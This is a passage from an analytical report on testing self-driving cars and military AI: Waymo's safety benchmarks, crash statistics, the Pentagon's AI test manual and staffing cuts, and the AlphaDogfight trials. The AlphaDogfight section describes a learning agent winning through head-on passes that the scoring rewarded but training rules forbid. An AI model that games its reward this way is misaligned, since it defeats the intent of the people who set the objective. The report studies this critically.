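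The result depends a lot on the reaction time. A model driver half a second slower would need almost 21 metres, and the crash at 20 metres would then count as unavoidable. A fixed reaction time is also unrealistic, because people respond sooner to some hazards than to others.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, tests its software against NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's response time is measured from the moment another road user does something a driver wouldn't expect, and it is shorter when the evidence builds up quickly. For example, the model responds faster to a car that shoots through a red light than to one that creeps into the junction. Waymo's researchers fitted these response times to recordings of real drivers. They simulate the same conflict with the model and with Waymo's software, and calculate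 whether each one crashes and, if so, how likely a serious injury is. To pass, the software has to do at least as well as the model across a group of similar scenarios, though not necessarily in each one.

In 2022 Waymo reported on reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON, its model of an alert driver, avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%), and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance. The NIEON result is more informative, because an alert driver would have prevented most of these deaths, which makes NIEON a much harder standard than the people who were actually driving.

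Waymo wrote the model, the software and the scoring rule, and outsiders can check only some of this. A library of human crashes also leaves out situations that only automated cars handle badly. The method can reward timid driving too. In the motorway example, an automated car that kept to 70 km/h would never have closed the gap, so it would pass no matter how many drivers it held up.

### How many miles it takes

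The alternative to simulation is to count deaths on real roads. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out in 2016 how long that would take. Americans had been dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet has that rate r, its chance of driving N miles without a death is very close to e^(−rN), which is the earlier formula for clean trials with each mile as a trial. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse therefore requires:

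e^(−rN) ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 3.0 / r

With r at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, N is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

These numbers depend on which human drivers are the standard. About three in ten US road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver, so leaving those deaths out would lower the rate to about 0.76.

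| Rate to show (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed with no deaths | With one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09, the average driver | 275 million | 435 million |
| 0.76, roughly the average without drunk-driving crashes | 394 million | 624 million |
| 0.545, half the average | 550 million | 870 million |

A very good fleet can still fail this test. If the cars were five times safer than the average driver, they would still have a 45% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take more than ten billion miles.

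These numbers were more discouraging in 2016 than they are now. A fleet of 3,000 cars covering 150 miles a day each would reach 275 million miles in about 20 months. But the company will have updated the software many times by then, and someone must decide whether the early miles still count. The calculation also doesn't help an authority that wants an answer before the cars go on the road.

### Crash records so far

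Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates gives clearer results sooner. Waymo's researchers compared the crashes in its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the cities where it operates. The Department for Transport cites their peer-reviewed results, which show 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

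The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo made a second comparison using liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had. The injury figure is based on two claims, against about 26 expected for human drivers. Even if Waymo was lucky and its expected count over that distance was seven, that would still be more than 70% below the human figure. Liability claims mostly follow fault, so they are a better measure of the crashes a driver causes than of all the crashes it is in. Waymo also did much better than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, so the age of people's cars doesn't explain the gap.

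Critics have reasonable complaints about both comparisons. Waymo supplied its own mileage and claims data, and its employees helped write the studies. A comparable human benchmark is difficult to construct because people don't report many minor crashes and Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Nearly all the miles studied were on city streets, mostly in places with mild weather. The results also don't transfer to other companies, as the department points out.

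None of this seems likely to account for a difference as large as 85%. The stronger objection is that these studies compare Waymo with an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which isn't the standard in the British Act. They also provide little evidence about deaths, because a fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without killing anybody.

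### When stopping is the failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many stopped at junctions and stayed there with traffic piling up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

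Waymo later explained that its cars sometimes request a confirmation check from remote staff before crossing a dark signal. With so many signals dark at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited. The company also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so they would cross more decisively, and to revise its emergency plans. State regulators said they were looking into the episode.

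Each of those cars was doing something safe, since a car that stands still when it is unsure hits nobody. Its stop would not worsen any of the crash figures above. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well, because the help desk could have answered at once. The service as a whole was at fault because it had only enough remote staff for ordinary days. The Pentagon's rule of testing the whole unit is meant to find this kind of problem.

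San Francisco had complained about stalled driverless cars for years. In August 2023 the city's fire department told the state that driverless cars had interfered with its crews dozens of times, and transit officials described blocked buses. The state utilities commission still voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise sell rides across the city at all hours.

By 2026 the complaint had reached the federal government. In a letter to developers that July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". The letter did not name a company or set a performance standard. According to The Next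 Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the details seemed to point to Waymo.

NHTSA's powers concern safety, so it treats a blocked ambulance as a danger to the public. That is fair, because the patient may die. But it leaves out delays that endanger no one, such as when a stalled taxi holds up a bus and makes forty people late for work.

A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would go further, requiring companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and cars to comply within two minutes when ordered to stay out of an area. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards for how automated cars deal with emergency workers, according to Fischer. These requirements are unusual in vehicle regulation because they measure how well the fleet fits in with emergency workers' jobs.

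None of the approvals described here sets a minimum for completed trips or a maximum for delay to other traffic. The British test is whether a car can travel "safely" and "legally", the second meaning an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". It would catch a car that blocks a junction where that is an offence, but would pass a car that never set off. California comes closer. It updated its rules on data reporting and emergency response in April 2026, and an earlier draft would have made companies report cars that became immobilised, but that would not have given a fleet a target.

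Regulators can probably leave trip completion to the market. A passenger whose taxi doesn't finish the trip knows it and can use another company next time, whereas patients usually can't tell that a drug is useless. Blocked traffic is different because the people stuck behind the car never chose it. A city could count the minutes each company's cars block a lane per 100,000 miles driven, and make that company's permit depend on the number. It could also switch off the signals in one district on a quiet Sunday, with the whole fleet running, and observe the results.

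### Which driver, and whose mistakes

The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the British Act, consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a later government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

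The best argument for a low bar is that waiting for safer cars leads to more deaths. Kalra and David Groves modelled this in 2017 and found that in most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The British government similarly argues against a standard higher than "careful and competent", because a rule stricter than the UN's would delay deployment and nobody has defined what it would require.

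But a sober, attentive driver who switches to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver is worse off, even if the country is better off because some drunk drivers have switched too. The careful and competent standard avoids that unfairness, which is a good reason to prefer it. In the government's workshops, people accepted this standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. An ideal driver like NIEON is a stricter standard in one respect, since even careful human drivers sometimes glance at their mirrors at the wrong moment. It works well as a test of reactions but less well as a legal minimum, because a car could fall slightly short of it and still be safer than almost everyone on the road.

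All of these drivers are poor standards for judging mistakes that a person would hardly ever make. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misread the collision and began pulling over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A careful driver might well have failed to avoid her, so the impact could have been excused under a reference model. But no model of a careful driver provides a way to score moving off with a person underneath the car. The designers had chosen pulling over because it was a safe manoeuvre.

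A fleet can still have a good crash rate despite this kind of error, if the error is rare enough. A family might accept that, and most regulators eventually would, if the same fleet prevented many ordinary deaths. Errors that many cars make together are harder to accept on those grounds. Human drivers in a power cut make their mistakes more or less separately, and most of them get through the junction. Cars running the same software and relying on the same remote staff can all stop on the same evening, so a fleet's average for the year may look excellent even though the city's ambulances couldn't move for one night. Britain's Act provides for a yearly assessment of how the whole self-driving fleet has performed, but the draft principles for that assessment concentrate on how each vehicle behaves.

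## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI-enabled systems

Vehicle regulators are still working out how to test software that drives, but the Pentagon's test office already has a procedure for testing software trained on data, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Under the manual, testers judge AI-enabled and autonomous systems as they judge other systems, by whether a unit can accomplish its mission with them. The manual covers several of the difficulties well, but it excludes the newest kinds of AI, and the test office lost most of its civilian posts within six months of publishing it.

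### Why test results don't carry over

Testers don't fly an aircraft at every combination of speed, height and weight. They understand aerodynamics well enough to test near the edges of the range and infer that the aircraft is safe between them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains why this inference fails for many systems that make decisions. A test design varies the conditions that testers expect to matter and assumes that those conditions cause the results. Aerodynamics works the same way for every aircraft, but two programs can do the same job using entirely different information.

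Their example is a driverless car that learns to drive in a region where every road has a curb or bank at its edge. If the car uses the rise in the ground to find the edge, it will pass every test in that region, but on a road beside a cliff it will detect no rise and drive off. The car behaves consistently throughout, but the testers were wrong about what it was responding to.

A similar mistake can undermine a well-designed experiment. Suppose testers vary the search drone's height, the light, the weather and the ground cover in a balanced set of 16 trials. For convenience, they place all the volunteers near a path, and the detector has learned to look for shapes beside paths. The trials would correctly measure how darkness affects the detection of people near paths, and the drone might score 90%. But it would miss a hiker who had fallen down a slope 200 metres from the nearest path, and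 more trials of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the 90%.

Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each make about 9.8 million combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one trial a minute, day and night. Even then, testers would have covered only the conditions they had thought to list.

Military testers worry a lot about "discontinuities", sudden changes in behaviour between two tested points. Porter and colleagues would rather testers looked for behaviour that nobody predicted, whether good or bad, than for places where good performance turns bad, as most do. A rescue team can plan around a drone that it knows is useless in fog. If the drone unexpectedly finds people in fog, the testers have learned that they don't know what the detector responds to, and that their other predictions are less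 reliable than they thought.

Learned systems also change. A developer may retrain the model every month, and because training usually involves some randomness, the same data can produce different models. Operating conditions change too, so a detector trained on summer images will have to work in snow. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, so repeating that test for monthly updates would take 708 trials a year. These changes are largely why the National Academies committee that studied the Air Force in 2023 rejected a single handover from developmental to operational testing for AI.

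Porter and colleagues' remedy is to test how a system decides as well as how it performs. A pressure mine's mechanism is so simple that testers need few trials to know it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. A robot sentry that shoots intruders does a similar job, but testers can't predict its errors until they know how it picks its targets. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to obtain a model of the system's decision-making, check it against the system's behaviour, and use it to predict results in untested conditions. They admit that extracting such a model is "easier said than done", and it is hard to do for large neural networks. The other approach is to accept that the system is opaque and sample its conditions of use as thoroughly as possible. The Pentagon's manual mostly takes this approach, though testers must also evaluate how well people can interpret the model's decisions.

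### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense manual divides the data for a learned model into four sets. Its main protection against a misleading score is never letting developers see the fourth set.

| Set | Purpose | Source | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers check the learning and tune the settings | The same population as the training data | Developers, with access for testers |
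| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Possibly the same population again | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers assess performance in operational conditions | New examples, including some unlike the training data | Testers only |

("Validation" here means neither checking that a system performs as intended nor checking a simulation against reality.)

Suppose the drone's developers collect 50,000 photographs in Colorado one summer and divide them into the first three sets. If the detector marks 90% of the people in the test set, that result is evidence only about summer photographs of Colorado. For the independent set, testers would start from scenarios the military already plans for, then add conditions missing from the training data, such as snow, and faulty inputs, such as pictures from a smeared lens. They would keep these images from the developers,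 who might otherwise unintentionally tune the detector to them. The outside firm that locked IDx-DR's software before its trial gave similar protection.

The rule has gaps. The independent set can have "no common instance" with the others and still contain nearly the same pictures, because two video frames taken half a second apart are separate instances. Separating the sets by flight or location would be safer. The independent set may also contain synthetic data, and if the same simulator produced the training data, the model may have learned the simulator's quirks. Secrecy also becomes less effective as developers learn something from each score testers report. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which helps.

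Testers also have to define what counts as enough data. The manual's two example measures are how much the test data differs from the training data and whether the data includes the combinations of conditions that occur in the field. Testers need both, because images close to the training set produce inflated scores, and images very unlike it may show conditions the system will never meet.

A few dozen well-chosen trials can cover every pair of settings, since the ten conditions with five settings each have 1,125 possible pairs and each trial covers 45 of them. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual lists. It would catch a detector that fails whenever dusk and forest coincide, if the failure is reliable enough to show up in a trial or two, but not one that fails on something nobody listed, as the Navy's helicopter did with sandbags. The manual gives no numerical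 threshold for adequate data, so each test team has to choose its own.

### Testing the model, the system and the crew

The manual requires testing the model inside the system, while testing it by itself is optional. Testing inside the system matters because installing the model can change it. A detector trained on large computers may have to run on a small chip aboard the drone, so engineers compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. The compressed version can make different mistakes. Testers also have to examine how the model interacts with the system's other parts and what happens when it is wrong.

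They then have to test the system with its users to see whether they can predict what it will do, notice when it has left the conditions it can handle, and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Patriot's crews in 2003 would probably have done badly on such a test, since their training had taught them to trust the software. One series of trials isn't enough because, as Porter and colleagues point out, trials in which an operator steps in can't show what the system would do alone, and trials without an operator can't show whether one could have stepped in.

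Testing continues after the system enters service. Test organisations must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, warn users or disengage the system, and return to an earlier version if performance falls. The program manager, the official who runs the purchase, must specify in advance what will trigger new operational testing.

Changes in the data are easier to detect than missed hikers. Software can detect that the drone's images have turned whiter since the first snow, even when nobody knows whether there are people in them. That warning is useful, but it doesn't show whether the detector is missing people. The team learns about a miss only if somebody finds the hiker another way, so monitoring is a poor substitute for staged searches with volunteers in known places.

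Porter and colleagues suggest a more cautious way to field systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate. They compare it to the training of medical residents. The military would first field the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. A rescue team could fly the drone for a season, search all the ground on foot anyway, and compare the drone's marks with what the searchers found. If the marks proved reliable in open country, the team could stop searching there on foot. This approach would not reduce safety, but it would save no time in the first season.

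### Safety as one part of the verdict

Under the manual, testers consider system safety when judging whether a system is effective and suitable. This includes, for example, minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". Testers also consider security, how well people can interpret the model, how well people and machine work together, and the department's five ethical principles, which say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

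An airworthiness authority, by contrast, can refuse a certificate on safety grounds however useful the aircraft would be. Under the manual, a search drone that never hurt anyone would still fail if it never found anyone. A drone that found most hikers in time but occasionally crashed into an empty hillside could pass, depending on how the testers weighed the crashes, and the manual contains no formula for weighing them. Test plans must also satisfy a separate directive on autonomous weapons where relevant, and the program manager still has to obtain any required certifications.

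### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model, such as the search drone's detector, learns from examples with known answers. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices lead to a goal, or to generative AI, which produces text, images and plans. The test office would add these once their test procedures mature.

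The exclusion has a good technical reason. Testers can score a detector against an independent set of images because someone knows where the people are in each one. They can't score a single manoeuvre in a dogfight this way, because its value depends on what both pilots do next. Staff plans pose a similar problem, since several different plans may all be sound. Yet these kinds of AI have advanced fastest since the manual appeared. The law still requires operational testing of major weapons that use them, but the exclusion leaves testers without AI-specific procedures.

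The manual appears to be still in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, shows no change to operational test policy after December 2024. In July, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), which still tells testers to follow the December 2024 instruction on operational testing and two of its companion manuals. *DoWI 3600.03* doesn't mention the AI manual, so it is only indirect evidence. DOT&E could still replace the manual. In the annual report it published in March 2026, its acting head, Carroll Quade, promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

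### The guidebooks for developmental testers

Developmental testers, who answer to a different Pentagon office, received two guidebooks in 2025. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the position that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It recommends involving testers while developers are still building the model, writing testable requirements, and using early results to shape how troops plan to use the system.

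It also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that software always stays within stated rules. Costello used them on the Navy helicopter's landing rules. Formal methods suit a rule such as "never descend within ten metres of an obstacle", provided the software has the obstacles' correct locations. They help much less with the search drone's main task, because nobody can write a complete definition of what a person looks like from the air.

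The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act in the physical world without a person in continuous control. Removing the operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It also exposes flaws in requirements, which the guidebook describes as often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, a human pilot can interpret an order to land somewhere suitable, but someone has to define "suitable" before a machine can follow it.

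Its methods include run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the complex system when it reaches a limit, and structured arguments like the safety cases that vehicle regulators want. Testers can also record a system's internal processing to help find out why it made a choice. Another method, task-based certification, would let an authority clear a machine for particular tasks. For example, the Navy's helicopter might have passed for landing in open desert but failed for landing in brush.

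The documents overlap for some systems and miss others almost entirely.

| System | Operational test manual, 2024 | AI guidebook, February 2025 | Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector that marks targets for a person | Covered | Covered | Outside its scope, because it advises and doesn't act |
| Robot vehicle that follows complex hand-written rules | Covered as an autonomous system | Outside its scope, because it is ordinary software | Covered |
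| Aircraft that learned to fly by reinforcement learning | Excluded | Mentioned, with fuller treatment promised | Covered as an autonomous system |
| Generative AI that drafts plans for a staff officer | Excluded | Left to a later edition | Outside its scope, because it doesn't act physically |

The last row is the most worrying because none of the three documents sets out how to test a generative assistant. Such an assistant can affect a mission without moving anything itself, if officers act on its plans.

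### Finding the AI and choosing what to measure

Rules for AI don't help with a system that nobody has identified as AI. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programs to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, although the center itself had counted several hundred, according to Porter and colleagues. They suspect that budgets and politics may have influenced the responses, but disagreement about the definition of AI probably contributed too.

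*Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, proposed a way round this shortly after the first guidebook appeared. It recommends identifying systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test, such as behaviour that depends heavily on training data, so that nobody has to settle what counts as AI. It also recommends contracts that require companies to disclose which parts of a system use such techniques, because testers and users may otherwise be dealing with "hidden AI". The manual already has test organisations work with program managers on contracts that give them access to training data, models and training methods. That is a strong provision, but testers need to know that a system contains a model before they can ask for its training data.

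CNAS also found the ethical principles too vague to test. The manual defines "equitable" as fair and unbiased, and leaves testers to decide how to measure that. For the search drone, testers might require that the detector find children nearly as often as adults, and people in dark clothing nearly as often as people in bright clothing. The second requirement is also a matter of effectiveness, since an injured hiker may be wearing either.

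CNAS also recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising their measures together, because a model's technical scores may not correspond to its results in operation. The Army's internal dispute over the Sergeant York shows why operators should be involved. The recommendation is harder to apply to independent testers, who lose some of their independence if they help choose a system's goals and then judge whether it met them. Keeping the independent test data secret partly protects that independence.

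The most practical proposal is to let testers accept more losses of uncrewed aircraft. The military's test safety rules were developed for crewed aircraft, in which a failure can kill the crew. Losing an uncrewed aircraft may cost money and delay the program, but no crew is at risk. Accepting more losses could let testers run more trials in difficult conditions, where failures teach them the most. The proposal wouldn't apply to an armed drone near a town, but it would apply to much of what the military tests over empty desert.

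### Fewer people to do more testing

Almost all of this advice makes more work for testers, who have to get involved earlier, build secret data sets, and keep checking systems for years after fielding. Meanwhile the test office has shrunk. Before May 2025 it had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. It was cut to 30 posts that month and had 45 by January 2026, and the recovery was uneven, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Space and strategic warfare fell from 14 posts to three and recovered to nine, while land warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for policy and emerging technologies, Military Times reported.

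The office's workload fell by less than its staff did. It had 265 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2024, about two for each authorised post. In fiscal 2025 it had 173, nearly six for each post just after the cut and about four once the number of posts reached 45. These ratios are crude, since not every post involves overseeing a program, but they fit what staff told GAO, which was that they had more programs or programs outside their expertise. Electronic warfare was one area where expertise was lacking. Missing expertise is a particular problem for AI, because officials need to be able to tell a diverse test set from a repetitive one to judge whether a test plan should be approved.

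The office gives rapid-prototyping programs the least attention, overseeing only about one in seven, although Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen that oversight. The law doesn't explicitly make the office responsible for these programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should. Rapid prototyping suits software that changes every few months, so many AI-enabled systems may reach troops without any independent review of their tests.

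The same order ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data. The office's staff lost access to the data for about two months. Testers need records like these to compare a new model with its predecessors, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo called some of the office's functions redundant and outside its legal duties, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). His larger argument was about speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November. Soldiers are in danger while they wait years for a better weapon, and a two-year delay can make a learned model obsolete. The test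 office also wants to reduce or remove the barriers between company, developmental and operational testing, which fits what the National Academies committee concluded about AI.

The argument supports earlier testing and less duplication much better than it supports having fewer independent testers. Overlapping the stages saves time only if operational testers are available at the start, and monitoring systems in service adds work that the old sequence didn't have. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely didn't reflect practices such as involving testers early. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. None had been carried out by August 2026, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office, which also complained that the department had provided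 no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had asked the testing office to report on the cuts' effects within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, and by May the report was late.

GAO has warned that weapons may reach troops with hidden faults, but no such case is known so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the people who would find and document such faults have left.

### Test reports behind a login

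The public can now see less of the evidence too. In July 2026 the test office withdrew annual reports from its public website, and readers are supposed to have a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, to open them. According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon's reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since the reports describe the shortcomings of many weapons over 25 years and software can collate them quickly.

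The removal was a weak response to that concern. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on August 17 that only the links had been removed and the files were still online. POGO then posted links to the reports. A foreign intelligence service will already have copies of the old reports, so the removal will mainly affect future ones.

Whether the law requires the Pentagon to publish the reports online is disputed. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes an obligation to do so. The passage of law that Warren's letter quotes requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever a report is restricted, but it doesn't mention a website. Congress can therefore keep receiving the findings after outside engineers and the press lose access to them. Losing public reports matters more for AI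 than for tanks or ships, because the manual lets each test team decide how much data is enough, and published results are the best way for outsiders to learn what the teams decided.

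## AI pilots and behaviour that is correct but unexpected

The Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the AI pilot that beat a human fighter pilot 5–0 in a 2020 simulation. A system trained this way learns whatever behaviour raises its score, so it may find ways of scoring that no instructor would teach. Testers then have to decide whether a strange manoeuvre is a fault or a good idea. They have faced this problem in a simulated dogfight, in a modified F-16 and now in the uncrewed fighters the US Air Force has started to buy.

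### A contest that rewarded aim

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's program, which came second, had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by the same score, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021).

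Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the DARPA program, wanted to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that software could learn basic manoeuvres, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). He said the software had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

The simulation had considerable limits. Instead of firing simulated weapons, an aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone two degrees wide that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. The rate of damage was highest at 500 feet and fell steadily to zero at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. No other flying rule could make an aircraft lose. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

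The software also received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers gave the human pilot a virtual-reality headset whose displays were meant to match the software's information. But Potomac Officers Club pointed out that he was still flying with a fake stick in a virtual seat.

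Under these rules, flying straight at the opponent was effective. Two jets that approach head-on, each at 400 knots, close at about 1,350 feet per second, so each spends about 1.9 seconds in the other's gun range. Because damage rises steadily as they approach, perfect aim throughout does as much harm as 0.9 seconds at the closest range. A jet following 2,500 feet behind its opponent would need more than four and a half seconds of perfect aim to do the same. Each jet can damage the other in a head-on pass, so the jet with the better aim wins, and the software had exact data and very fast reactions. Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, said in a live Q&A that controlling the aircraft at a high rate had helped the software make some of these shots (Aviation Today, 2020).

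US training rules keep fighters at least 500 feet apart and forbid human pilots from making nearly head-on gun attacks, because at that closing speed the jets would meet about 0.4 seconds after passing the 500-foot mark. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the trials, said the AI took shots nobody would attempt in training.

The software had done exactly what the score rewarded. DeMay and colleagues warn that developers who add points for intermediate steps, to speed up learning, often encourage behaviour they never intended. That doesn't explain the head-on passes, because the contest's own scoring also rewarded those passes. The organisers had left the danger of a collision out of the definition of winning. The rule against the tactic exists because pilots practise dogfights thousands of times, and losing two crews to win a practice fight would be absurd. In combat the same shot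 might be worth the risk, particularly for an aircraft with nobody on board.

### Turning training rules into software limits

Software that flies a real aircraft must follow the rules that the simulation left out. From December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School let learned software fly the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt to run experimental flight software. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off. It first fought simulated opponents, then in September 2023 a crewed F-16, still with simulated weapons. The tests against the F-16 began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

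Since 2020, the main test of success had become whether the software could dogfight under the training rules without endangering anybody. The safety pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights, and officials declined to say which side had won. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said in a U.S. Air Force release that the lessons applied to every task given to an autonomous system. On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the AI-piloted jet after weeks of preparatory tests that Johns Hopkins APL helped to run. His flight was good evidence of how much the team trusted the aircraft, but it added little evidence of how well it could fight.

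Engineers can put a training rule into software in two ways. One is to subtract points whenever the software breaks the rule while learning. Suppose a win earns one point and passing within 500 feet of another aircraft loses 0.2. The software will learn to break the rule whenever doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. A larger penalty makes violations rarer, but it can also teach the software to keep its distance and never fight.

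The other way is run-time assurance, which *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020) recommends for flight tests. A monitor for the separation rule would predict both flight paths and turn the aircraft away in time. If turning clear takes two seconds, the monitor has to act at about 3,200 feet in a head-on pass at 1,350 feet per second. That is beyond the range of the simulated gun in the 2020 contest, so the monitor would reliably enforce the rule but also prevent the head-on shots that worked so well there.

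Livermore and Leonard's handbook also suggests mixing real and simulated elements. A real aircraft can fight a simulated opponent, so there is no collision if the software flies too close. Before flying the software on an uncrewed jet, testers can also try it on a crewed substitute, as they did with the X-62A, whose safety pilots could take over.

Limits like these complicate operational testing, because commanders may want an uncrewed fighter to take risks in war that its training limits forbid. If they loosen the limits, the aircraft that goes to war behaves differently from the one testers approved. If they keep the limits, the enemy can learn to exploit an aircraft that always turns away. Testers could also test the wartime settings against simulated opponents and report those results separately.

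### The wrong turn

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two are in flight test. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). The software that decides what the jet does on a mission, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, is separate from the autopilot and the airframe. A government-owned interface lets the Air Force use different companies' mission autonomy software on either jet.

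Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A, and describes the experience in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026). On the first live flight of one of these aircraft under the mission software, in late 2025, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed within a set area and work out for itself which way to turn to stay there. An ordinary autopilot could have done this by following fixed rules. The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He overrode it and sent it to a preplanned heading because another unexpected turn might have led to a mid-air collision.

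Search compares the job to handling a dog. His instinct as a test pilot is to stop when a machine does something surprising, and existing procedures also treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. He argues that this will waste the new aircraft, which are valuable because they find solutions the operator hasn't thought of. He says operators should therefore expect behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected", and judge it on its merits.

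Search gives the example of a patrol over an area that loses one corner. A human pilot would follow the new boundary, while the software might cut across to cover more ground. That could be a sensible decision or a fault, and Search says operators have no guidance on how to tell which. He has reviewed three draft volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft. He wants a single manual for commanding such software on any aircraft, which operators could update without changing each aircraft's own manual.

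The manual would do three things:

- **Classify tasks by how hard they are for the software.** A human who has flown close air support for 20 years might struggle in a stealth bomber. Software trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape.
- **Attach probabilities.** Simulators would produce a map of how reliably the software does each task under each set of conditions. Operators would also consider how far live sensor data differ from the training data.
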